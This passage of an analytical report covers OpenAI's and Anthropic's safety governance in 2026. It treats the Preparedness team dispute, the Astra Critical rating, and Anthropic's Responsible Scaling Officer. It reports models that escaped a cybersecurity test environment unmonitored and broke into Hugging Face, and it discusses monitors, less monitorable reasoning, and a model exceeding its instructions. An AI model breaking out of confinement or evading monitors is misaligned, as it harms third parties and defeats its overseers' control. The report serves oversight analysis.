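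California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

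That resembles the February allegation, but the state centred its case on the July attack and sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant under the unfair competition law. That is far below SB 53's maximum, but these laws may be easier to use. The state could win by showing that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models, without asking a judge to decide what the cybersecurity row of the Preparedness Framework means.

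## The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, 2024 to 2026

In July 2026, the month its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reorganised its safety staff. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a few specialists without a head of their own are still a team. OpenAI had already tried something similar in 2025.

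### Three heads and a ten-month gap

Aleksander Madry, who set up the team in 2023, led it for about nine months. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning, in which models work through a problem before they answer. The company told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the job looked much less prominent than his old one. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that AI safety remained a related part of his work.

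OpenAI did not announce the change publicly. The newsletter Obsolete later quoted a former senior employee who found it alarming because Madry had at one point been "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered". If this one anonymous opinion is right, the team's influence came more from its head than from the framework.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, an early member of the team who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, managed the daily work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) names Lilian Weng, then a senior safety executive, as sharing responsibility for preparedness with Candela. Weng left the company in November 2024. The following March, Candela also gave up the post and became what he called an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He announced this on LinkedIn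 three weeks later, the day before OpenAI published its revised framework, which he had helped prepare. Later that year he moved again, to lead recruiting.

OpenAI then went about ten months without a permanent head of Preparedness. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work, in areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. The company had also put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Its chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had been in the job for two months and was responsible for judging which safeguards were necessary.

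Much of what the Financial Times reported in 2026 had happened before. The main difference is that OpenAI now divided its teams by type of danger, such as biological threats or cyberattacks, whereas in 2025 it had divided them by type of work, such as testing models or building safeguards.

OpenAI made some of its most important safety decisions while it had no head of Preparedness, including the decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. The process can evidently work for a while without one. It is harder to know how well it worked, because outsiders cannot tell what a head would have noticed that the others missed.

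### The job OpenAI advertised in December 2025

Altman announced the search for a new head on 27 December 2025. The job offered a salary of $555,000, which several news outlets rounded to $550,000, plus equity. He warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing makes one person directly responsible for capability evaluations, threat models and safeguards, and for combining them into a single "safety pipeline". Threat models should come first, so that evaluations can test whether the model helps with the hardest steps and safeguards can block that help. If different people do this work without talking to each other, the company may end up with a good test of a capability no attacker needs, or a safeguard against the wrong step.

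The new head would also guide how the company interpreted the results, make sure they "directly inform launch decisions", and keep revising the framework. OpenAI offered only a "small, high-impact team", so the head would depend on other departments for much of the work. The listing also asked for experience of "shipping high-quality work on tight timelines". Testers had evaluated GPT-4o in a week, for example.

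SiliconANGLE said the job included the power to determine when a model needs more safeguards or limits on its release. That goes further than the listing, which gives the head influence over launch decisions but no authority to make them. Under the 2025 rules, which do not name the Preparedness team, the SAG makes recommendations and leadership decides. Leadership may still find it hard to ignore a well-paid executive with sole responsibility for catastrophic risk.

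Altman's announcement also mentioned users' mental health, which had been product safety work. In the job listing, the examples of major risk areas are cybersecurity and biology, and mental health appears only among the employee benefits. When Altman then invited applications, he talked about cyberattacks, biology and systems that can improve themselves.

He probably mentioned mental health because it was in the news. Rogelberg notes that OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits in 2025 over ChatGPT's conversations with vulnerable users. If he meant the reference to mental health literally, he was asking a small team that already needed biologists and cybersecurity experts to take on a second job that needs clinicians and data about users.

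On 3 February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro announced that he was taking the post. He had spent nine months on Anthropic's technical staff, and before that was a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic training data for its Gemini models, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* quotes Altman calling him "by far the best candidate". Scandinaro wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was "not much time".

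The head of Preparedness faced his first controversy soon after he started. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex two days into his tenure, so he is unlikely to have had much say in whether the model needed safeguards against misalignment. He held the post for roughly six months.

### The July reorganisation

Preparedness belonged to the Safety Systems department, whose head, Johannes Heidecke, left OpenAI in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company used his departure to merge safety and research under a new vice-president role. Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research, took the role. According to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems and reported to Glaese. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, hinted at the reasoning when he told Wired about the growing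 demands on safety.

Other experienced people were leaving. Agarwal left in July, though she may already have handed over the job of SAG chair, which has a one-year term. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist, resigned four days before the news about Heidecke. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August. One source told Axios that people saw the summer's executive departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). That may be true of some of the sales and operations executives who also left. Within a few weeks, the new head of preparedness lost his department's leader, and the company lost the person who had run its safety governance the year before.

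OpenAI had also broken up several other safety teams since 2024:

- It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, the month both of its leaders left.
- It closed the AGI readiness team that October, after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and other departments absorbed the staff. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level AI that OpenAI is trying to build.)
- It disbanded the mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. Achiam had led that team before he became chief futurist.

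With that history, reporters had little reason to doubt that Preparedness was next.

### What the Financial Times reported and what OpenAI denied

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects, including biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. According to Calcalist's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together. An unnamed source spoke of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough.

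On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told news outlets that had repeated the story, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety".

The outlets handled OpenAI's denial differently. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes an apology for inaccurate information. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) put the denial at the top of the article and left the original text unchanged. The Next Web acknowledged in the correction that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division by subject.

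In both accounts, different leaders are responsible for different dangers, and most of the same people could still be doing most of the same work. Engadget refers to "staff cuts", but Constantin found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The accounts still disagree about whether these people form one team. OpenAI's statement does not settle this, because if the members now worked in different departments and rarely met, OpenAI could truthfully say it had kept the team and the Financial Times could truthfully say it had been disbanded.

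The most informative detail is the reported change in Scandinaro's role, but the evidence for it is weak. Engadget "understands" that he is no longer head of Preparedness and that this is the only change to the team, but does not give its source. OpenAI's statement does not mention him or name a new head of Preparedness.

If Engadget is right, the one change was large. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had advertised for someone to coordinate evaluations, threat models and safeguards across every subject. In its August statement, the only person overseeing all three subjects is Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

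### Evidence since August

OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical in September, so it has continued to assess catastrophic risk. The Financial Times never claimed that the company had stopped doing so.

Two OpenAI job advertisements seem to support the company's denial. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* describes "the Preparedness team" in the present tense, as a group that measures dangerous capabilities, keeps safeguards on track and maintains the framework. *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* lists self-improvement as part of the same team's work. But neither advertisement is dated, and companies often leave old descriptions in place after a reorganisation.

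The resignation of David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, is weaker evidence for the other side. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". This is a serious criticism of a company whose mistakes could be catastrophic, but it concerns habits that long predate July.

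In November OpenAI published two documents about how it manages these risks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated test environments during research, close monitoring when staff use the model, and protections against misuse after public release. Good controls at each stage could matter more than which team people work on.

Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and a procedure for resolving disputes. The evaluators may learn more about the new structure than any journalist has, but their task is to assess the models and the protections, so they may have no reason to ask who reports to whom.

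### One team or several specialists?

Some dangers span more than one specialty, and this is a good reason to have a dedicated team. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a model that might combine hacking ability with the ability to work alone for a long time. A cybersecurity specialist can test the hacking, and a self-improvement specialist can test something close to the autonomy. Both can do their work well and still miss the problem unless someone is responsible for asking what a model with both abilities would do inside OpenAI's own network.

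OpenAI has made this case itself. It advertised for a threat modeler within Preparedness to serve as a "central node" across all these risks and work with separate leads for biology and cybersecurity. Subject leads and a central view can therefore coexist. But OpenAI offered the threat modeler $325,000 and the head of Preparedness $555,000. Though pay is a crude guide to rank, the gap suggests that the threat modeler would have less influence with senior executives.

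Rank matters most when people disagree. Suppose the biology lead wants two more weeks to test a model due to launch on Tuesday. If Preparedness has its own head, that person can take the request to the SAG and argue with the product executives as a near equal. If the biology lead works for the person who promised the model by Tuesday, the request may never reach the SAG. The structure OpenAI describes falls between these two. The lead can go to Jain, who works in safety, but in July Jain reported to a vice-president responsible for research as well as safety.

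A single team also makes it easier to know who is responsible. One former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised, whether it had kept those promises, or whose job that was. The employee did not say when this was, and it may well have been while the team had a head. If so, having a head was not enough to make responsibilities clear.

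Critics tend to underrate the case for spreading the specialists out. A separate team may see a new model only when it is almost finished. A biologist who works beside the people training it can spot a worrying ability months earlier, and can ask them to remove dangerous material from the training data instead of adding a monitor at the end. The specialists also have less in common than the name "Preparedness" suggests. Someone who tests whether a model can fix a failed laboratory procedure may learn more from the researchers who trained it on biology than from a colleague who attacks simulated networks. This is roughly what Brockman meant by deeper integration.

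The dedicated team's record doesn't support its defenders much either, because a team can have a name, a head and a page on the company's website and still be weak. In May 2024 Preparedness had its own well-known leader but got only a week to test GPT-4o. It had a leader again in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment. Superalignment had two prominent leaders but never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to Fortune reporting cited by Obsolete.

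Putting specialists close to the models seems right for testing and building safeguards, but wrong for raising objections. OpenAI could use a different structure for each purpose. The biologists could sit with the researchers every day while somebody outside research set their pay, heard their complaints and read all the results together. The SAG can do some of that reading, since it receives reports on every subject, but it depends on what staff choose to put in them. If no specialist has tested two abilities in combination, the advisers will have no result to question.

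### Telling a renamed team from a weaker one

The word "disbanded" is a poor guide, and so is an organisation chart. Several facts about how the work happens would be more useful:

- **Time and computing power.** Suppose thirty people worked full-time on preparedness in June, and forty now spend a third of their time on it. The company could announce that more people than ever work on catastrophic risk, although the total effort would have fallen by more than half.
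- **Access to models.** If specialists now start testing earlier in training, integration is doing what Brockman said it would. If they have less time before launch than they had in the spring, it is not.
- **Responsibility for the whole.** OpenAI could name the person who signs the Capabilities Report for all subjects, and who has to explain a danger that falls between them.
- **Pay and promotion.** A specialist whose bonus depends on launching a model on time has a reason to find it safe.
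- **Disagreements.** The SAG's records could show how often the subject leads ask for more testing or stronger safeguards, and how often they get them.

Fewer disagreements could mean that the leads are settling problems earlier because they work beside the researchers, or that they have stopped complaining. One can tell which by looking at what changed in the models. Integration is probably working if the safeguards get stronger as objections disappear, but probably not if launches only get faster.

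Outsiders can see very little of this, but they can compare system cards from before and after July to check whether OpenAI still runs as many tests, gives outside experts as much time, and considers abilities in combination. They can also monitor the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which gives the Head of Preparedness a role in proposing changes. If OpenAI permanently eliminates the post and updates the framework, it may have to explain why publicly.

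## Astra: the first OpenAI model rated Critical, 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was reorganising its safety staff, its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. By early September, the company had paused some of its training. It had also rated another model, Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and released it to the public. OpenAI had not finished writing its rules for Critical models and had never used them before.

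### Why nobody was monitoring the model that escaped

The models broke out during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra was not involved. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. Another was an unreleased model that, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had deactivated and had not named by September.

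After some retrospective testing, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the attack. The models in the original test were evidently running without them. More than a year earlier, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman had praised the 2025 text for covering the danger from misaligned models inside the company, but found its proposed safeguards against them inadequate.

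No one was monitoring the model that escaped, either. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on its own staff's use of frontier models and on the main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskiest. It left some other runs in which a model could use tools unmonitored, apparently including the July test.

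"For AI, you should expect the unexpected," Pachocki said. Forecasting has been one of the preparedness team's duties since 2023, and some forecasts will always be wrong. The more serious mistake was letting a forecast decide whether to monitor a model. If staff leave a model unmonitored because they expect it to be weak, they won't find out that it is strong until it does damage. This is especially risky during capability tests, which a company runs because it doesn't yet know what the model can do. Forecasts are better used to decide how much protection a model needs beyond a minimum that every model gets.

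OpenAI has since moved some way towards such a minimum. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as Sol, and whenever Astra uses tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

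The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This gives fairly ordinary employees a power that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) lacks, since the work stops unless somebody can show that it is safe. But the system still depends partly on a forecast, because someone has to judge that a model is as capable as Sol before the monitoring becomes compulsory. OpenAI got a judgement of that kind wrong in July.

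### The decisions of July to September

OpenAI made at least seven important decisions about its models between the break-in and Astra's release.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it, according to OpenAI's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the break-in | Stop frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then clear each kind of work separately | Not stated |
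| After the break-in | Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release | Not stated |
| 6 August | Conclude that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and pause work on it that does not meet stricter security rules | Not stated |
| 18 August | Announce changes to the Preparedness Framework, and keep the largest planned training run on hold | Not stated |
| 28 August | Restart a large training run | Not stated |
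| 1 September | Announce that Astra is Critical | Not stated |
| 3 September | Release Astra, with limits on its cybersecurity abilities | The SAG made a recommendation and leadership decided |

In August, OpenAI disclosed its concerns quickly, without waiting for firmer results. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the worrying results had arrived over the previous few days, and that staff had concluded only the night before that they could not rule out Critical. OpenAI also paused training, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI wrote that its security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

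### Did OpenAI halt development?

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level. OpenAI had not specified any in 2025, and its lists of example safeguards and required security practices were for High models only. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical.

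OpenAI stopped some of its work and continued the rest. It held back the larger training runs for future versions of Astra until late August, and on 18 August a "significant number" of other Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A few small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Meanwhile, smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, as did Astra work that already met the new security rules. The two-week pause was a response to the break-in, not to the rule about Critical models.

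Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework requires OpenAI to halt development, not just slow it.

OpenAI has two possible defences. One is that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical, so the rule did not yet apply. This defence is weak, because the company had treated earlier models as High when it could not rule out High, and its framework calls for additional safeguards during development even when it only forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

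The better defence is that OpenAI specified the standards and enforced them at the same time. On 7 August it listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused any Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements. If the list counts as a specification, the rule allowed the remaining work to continue.

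The list is a thin specification, though, because it names kinds of control without stating how strong each one must be. OpenAI was also still putting the controls in place. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the previous weeks. It did not explain until 1 September, four days after restarting the large training run, that the safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model acting without authorisation. OpenAI may have had a complete internal standard by then, but none of these announcements contains one as detailed as the 2025 list for High.

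OpenAI also released Astra before updating its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, 16 days before the release, that the rewrite was under way. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a replacement. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 hardly counts as the promised update, because OpenAI left the Preparedness Framework in place.

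The halting rule was supposed to make OpenAI decide how much protection was enough before it had a valuable model waiting. In August the company was setting that standard while it prepared Astra for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose the safeguards to match the danger or to meet the launch date. Writing the standard late did let OpenAI use what it learned from the break-in, which it could not have known in April 2025, and rules probably fit better when they are written for an existing model. If OpenAI published the standard it used, without the details that would help attackers, it would at least have one set in advance for the next Critical model.

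### The evidence for the Critical rating

To be Critical in cybersecurity under the 2025 rules, a model must exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or invent and carry out new attacks given only a goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of these abilities:

- **A web browser.** OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's protections and ran its own code, though the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.
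- **An operating system.** Within 12 hours it found several unknown flaws and used one to gain greater control of the computer.
- **Known browser flaws.** Astra scored 100 percent on a public test with 41 flaws, but OpenAI suspected that it remembered some of them from training. In one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead.
- **Software that confines AI models.** OpenAI built 22 challenges around the sort of software it uses in its own systems. Astra beat ten of them and Sol beat one.
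- **Outside tests.** The security company Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

This evidence is strong but does not quite settle whether Astra meets the definition of Critical, which requires success against "many" well-defended systems. The expert-led tests that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results could have supported a rating of High, which would have let OpenAI avoid an argument about the halting rule, but the company chose Critical. This decision is therefore better evidence than the ChatGPT agent case that OpenAI will accept an inconvenient rating.

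Most of the inconvenience to OpenAI came before the rating. It made the harder decision on 6 August, when it interrupted work on a major model because of preliminary results. By 1 September it already considered its safeguards good enough, and it released Astra two days later.

### The conditions of release

OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first public warning. It gave the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted people who defend computer systems. When OpenAI asked Astra to write attacks that prove a flaw is real, the model completed 2.4 percent of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92 percent under the Daybreak Blue settings.

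For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of disguised cybersecurity attacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and it refuses more kinds of request from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. A separate monitor can pause the model's work if it detects signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. Because the monitor runs alongside the model and does not approve each step in advance, some harm could happen before it intervenes.

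Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these protections might also stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the problem and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

A more serious problem, which OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), is that Astra's written reasoning reveals less to a monitor than Sol's did. This is uncomfortable in the next model, since monitoring was one of the main lessons of July. OpenAI responds that Astra is also much less likely to misbehave. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, run without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into planted targets 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, the company added a warning to the system card that such results do not establish that the model is reliable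 in other settings.

Outside testers were also short of time, as OpenAI's own testers had been with GPT-4o. The UK government's AI Security Institute could not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent, and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but it is odd that the company released its first Critical model before the institute had finished testing one of the model's main safeguards.

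### What OpenAI has disclosed about who decided

The clearest evidence of the SAG's role is OpenAI's statement in the system card that an internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed its ordinary review process for the release itself. The statement also implies that the SAG supported the launch, although OpenAI did not publish the group's advice.

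In its August and September announcements, OpenAI did not disclose whether the SAG was responsible for the 6 August finding or the Critical rating, whether any member disagreed, whether the group asked for more tests, or who made the final decision. The announcements also do not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which may have followed every step or may have learned of some decisions only after leadership had made them.

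The most important of these gaps is the lack of a procedure for restarting the large training run. The 2025 rules describe in some detail how the SAG reviews a deployment but don't cover resuming paused training, so leadership could presumably restart the run whenever it liked. With a Critical model, restarting training matters as much as releasing the model, because it can do harm inside the company before any customer has access. The rewritten framework could fix this fairly easily by requiring a written recommendation from the SAG, with a copy to the SSC, before a paused run resumes.

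### Objections from inside the company

After the break-in, a public letter, Pacing the Frontier, called for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. The letter was a mild challenge, because the companies did not oppose it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier AI companies had signed such a letter.

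OpenAI responded by adopting the word, describing its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development". Pachocki called for tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries. But a short pause by one company is quite different from what the signatories wanted. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. If each company judges for itself whether to slow down, one that pauses may fall behind.

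In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, because these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". All three had worked on problems related to the Astra case. Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor and had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on tests of alignment. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

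In the letter they respond to several accusations. They deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni say their dealings with outside organisations were part of their jobs and followed the company's norms, while OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and writes that she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes, and had already asked the company to remove her access.

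The letter gives one side of a dispute over dismissals, and OpenAI may have had evidence that it leaves out. But the researchers' main worry does not depend on who was right. They argue that their former colleagues no longer know which contacts with outsiders could get them fired, and may become afraid to raise concerns. That would harm the SAG, because its members learn about a model largely from reports that such employees write. The 2025 rules give neither the SAG nor the SSC a stated role in protecting those employees, although staff can report violations through a company policy.

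The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would help even if every dismissal was justified. They also asked it to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and not to pursue developments that make models still harder to monitor. OpenAI had already written in Astra's system card that it would not accept further losses in monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing its models were aligned. It did not disclose the limit, so the researchers were asking for a firmer commitment than the company had given.

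When David Robinson resigned, he criticised OpenAI for relying on trial and error, and the events of the summer partly support his criticism. OpenAI extended its monitoring after an unmonitored model escaped, and tightened the isolation of its test systems after models broke out of them. The August warning about Astra is a counterexample, because the company acted on test results before the model had caused any known harm. OpenAI had written in September that its responsibilities included "a willingness to slow down" when protections were not sufficient.

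### How much the outside assessors may see

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company named the first four organisations to get it, including METR and Apollo Research. METR's inclusion addresses one of the dismissed researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use their firing as a reason to stop working with METR.

The assessors can examine some internal models and training processes, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. With that access, they could learn a lot about whether a safeguard works.

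Critics object mainly to the limits on assessors talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow remits and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to speak to employees. She also said that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo said that its assessors may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

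OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can ask the company for a statement about things they have learned informally.

Some restrictions are reasonable, because an outside evaluator may also work with OpenAI's competitors, and Slack messages contain trade secrets and private matters unrelated to safety. The approved list is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer notices that a training run has no monitoring, as happened with some runs before the break-in, and a manager tells her not to worry about it. She is probably not on the list, because nobody knew in advance that she would have something to report. If the assessors have to tell OpenAI before they can discuss it with her, she may say nothing, especially after the dismissals in October. OpenAI could keep the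 list for routine interviews and let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence about a safety concern.

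## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and internal review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying out its safety framework. The RSO and the chief executive decide together whether a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic's rules don't provide for an equivalent of OpenAI's SAG. Anthropic published the first version of the framework in September 2023, three months before OpenAI announced the SAG.

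### What the officer decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, decides what the policy means when it is unclear, proposes changes to it, and makes sure the work has enough resources. Staff can report suspected breaches to the RSO, who also checks major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy. A similar check might have helped prevent Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

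The main document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks.

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.
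4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees elect most of the board and may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026.

The directors learn of the decision only after it is made, but they receive the critics' comments automatically, which OpenAI's rules no longer guarantee. The directors and the trustees must approve the report themselves in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. OpenAI has a similar clause about rivals but judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

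The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. If both must approve, the RSO has a veto, which the SAG has never had. But the policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO, and an RSO whom the chief executive can replace would have to use a veto sparingly.

Anthropic releases most new models between Risk Reports. It publishes a separate analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For other releases, the RSO can rely on the last report, which may be months old.

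### The 2026 revisions

Anthropic changed the policy five times between February and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Replaces fixed requirements for future models with Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for AI that automates AI research, and states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
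| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and entitles it to regular briefings |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again, and guarantees the full, unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The February rewrite mattered most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It now presents the strictest protections as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for example if it is clearly ahead of its rivals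 with a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. Both may be right, since people can rely on a promise that was unwise to make.

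The change also makes the choice of officer more important. The old policy required Anthropic to hold back a model until it had adequate protections, whereas now two people weigh the model's risks against its benefits.

### Who tests, who challenges and who blocks misuse

The Frontier Red Team does much of the work that OpenAI gave its Preparedness team. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a group that stress-tests models to learn everything they can do and to anticipate what comes next, particularly in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. The group also develops defences, including a service that looks for flaws in open-source software.

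Alignment researchers study whether a model might act against its developers' intentions, and an internal Stress-Testing Team challenges the company's conclusions. For its pilot report on the risks as of summer 2025, Anthropic (2025) showed this team and the outside evaluator METR every passage it had removed from the public version, asked both whether the removals were justified, and edited the report in response to their reviews. Anthropic also showed the team the withheld parts of its 2026 report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

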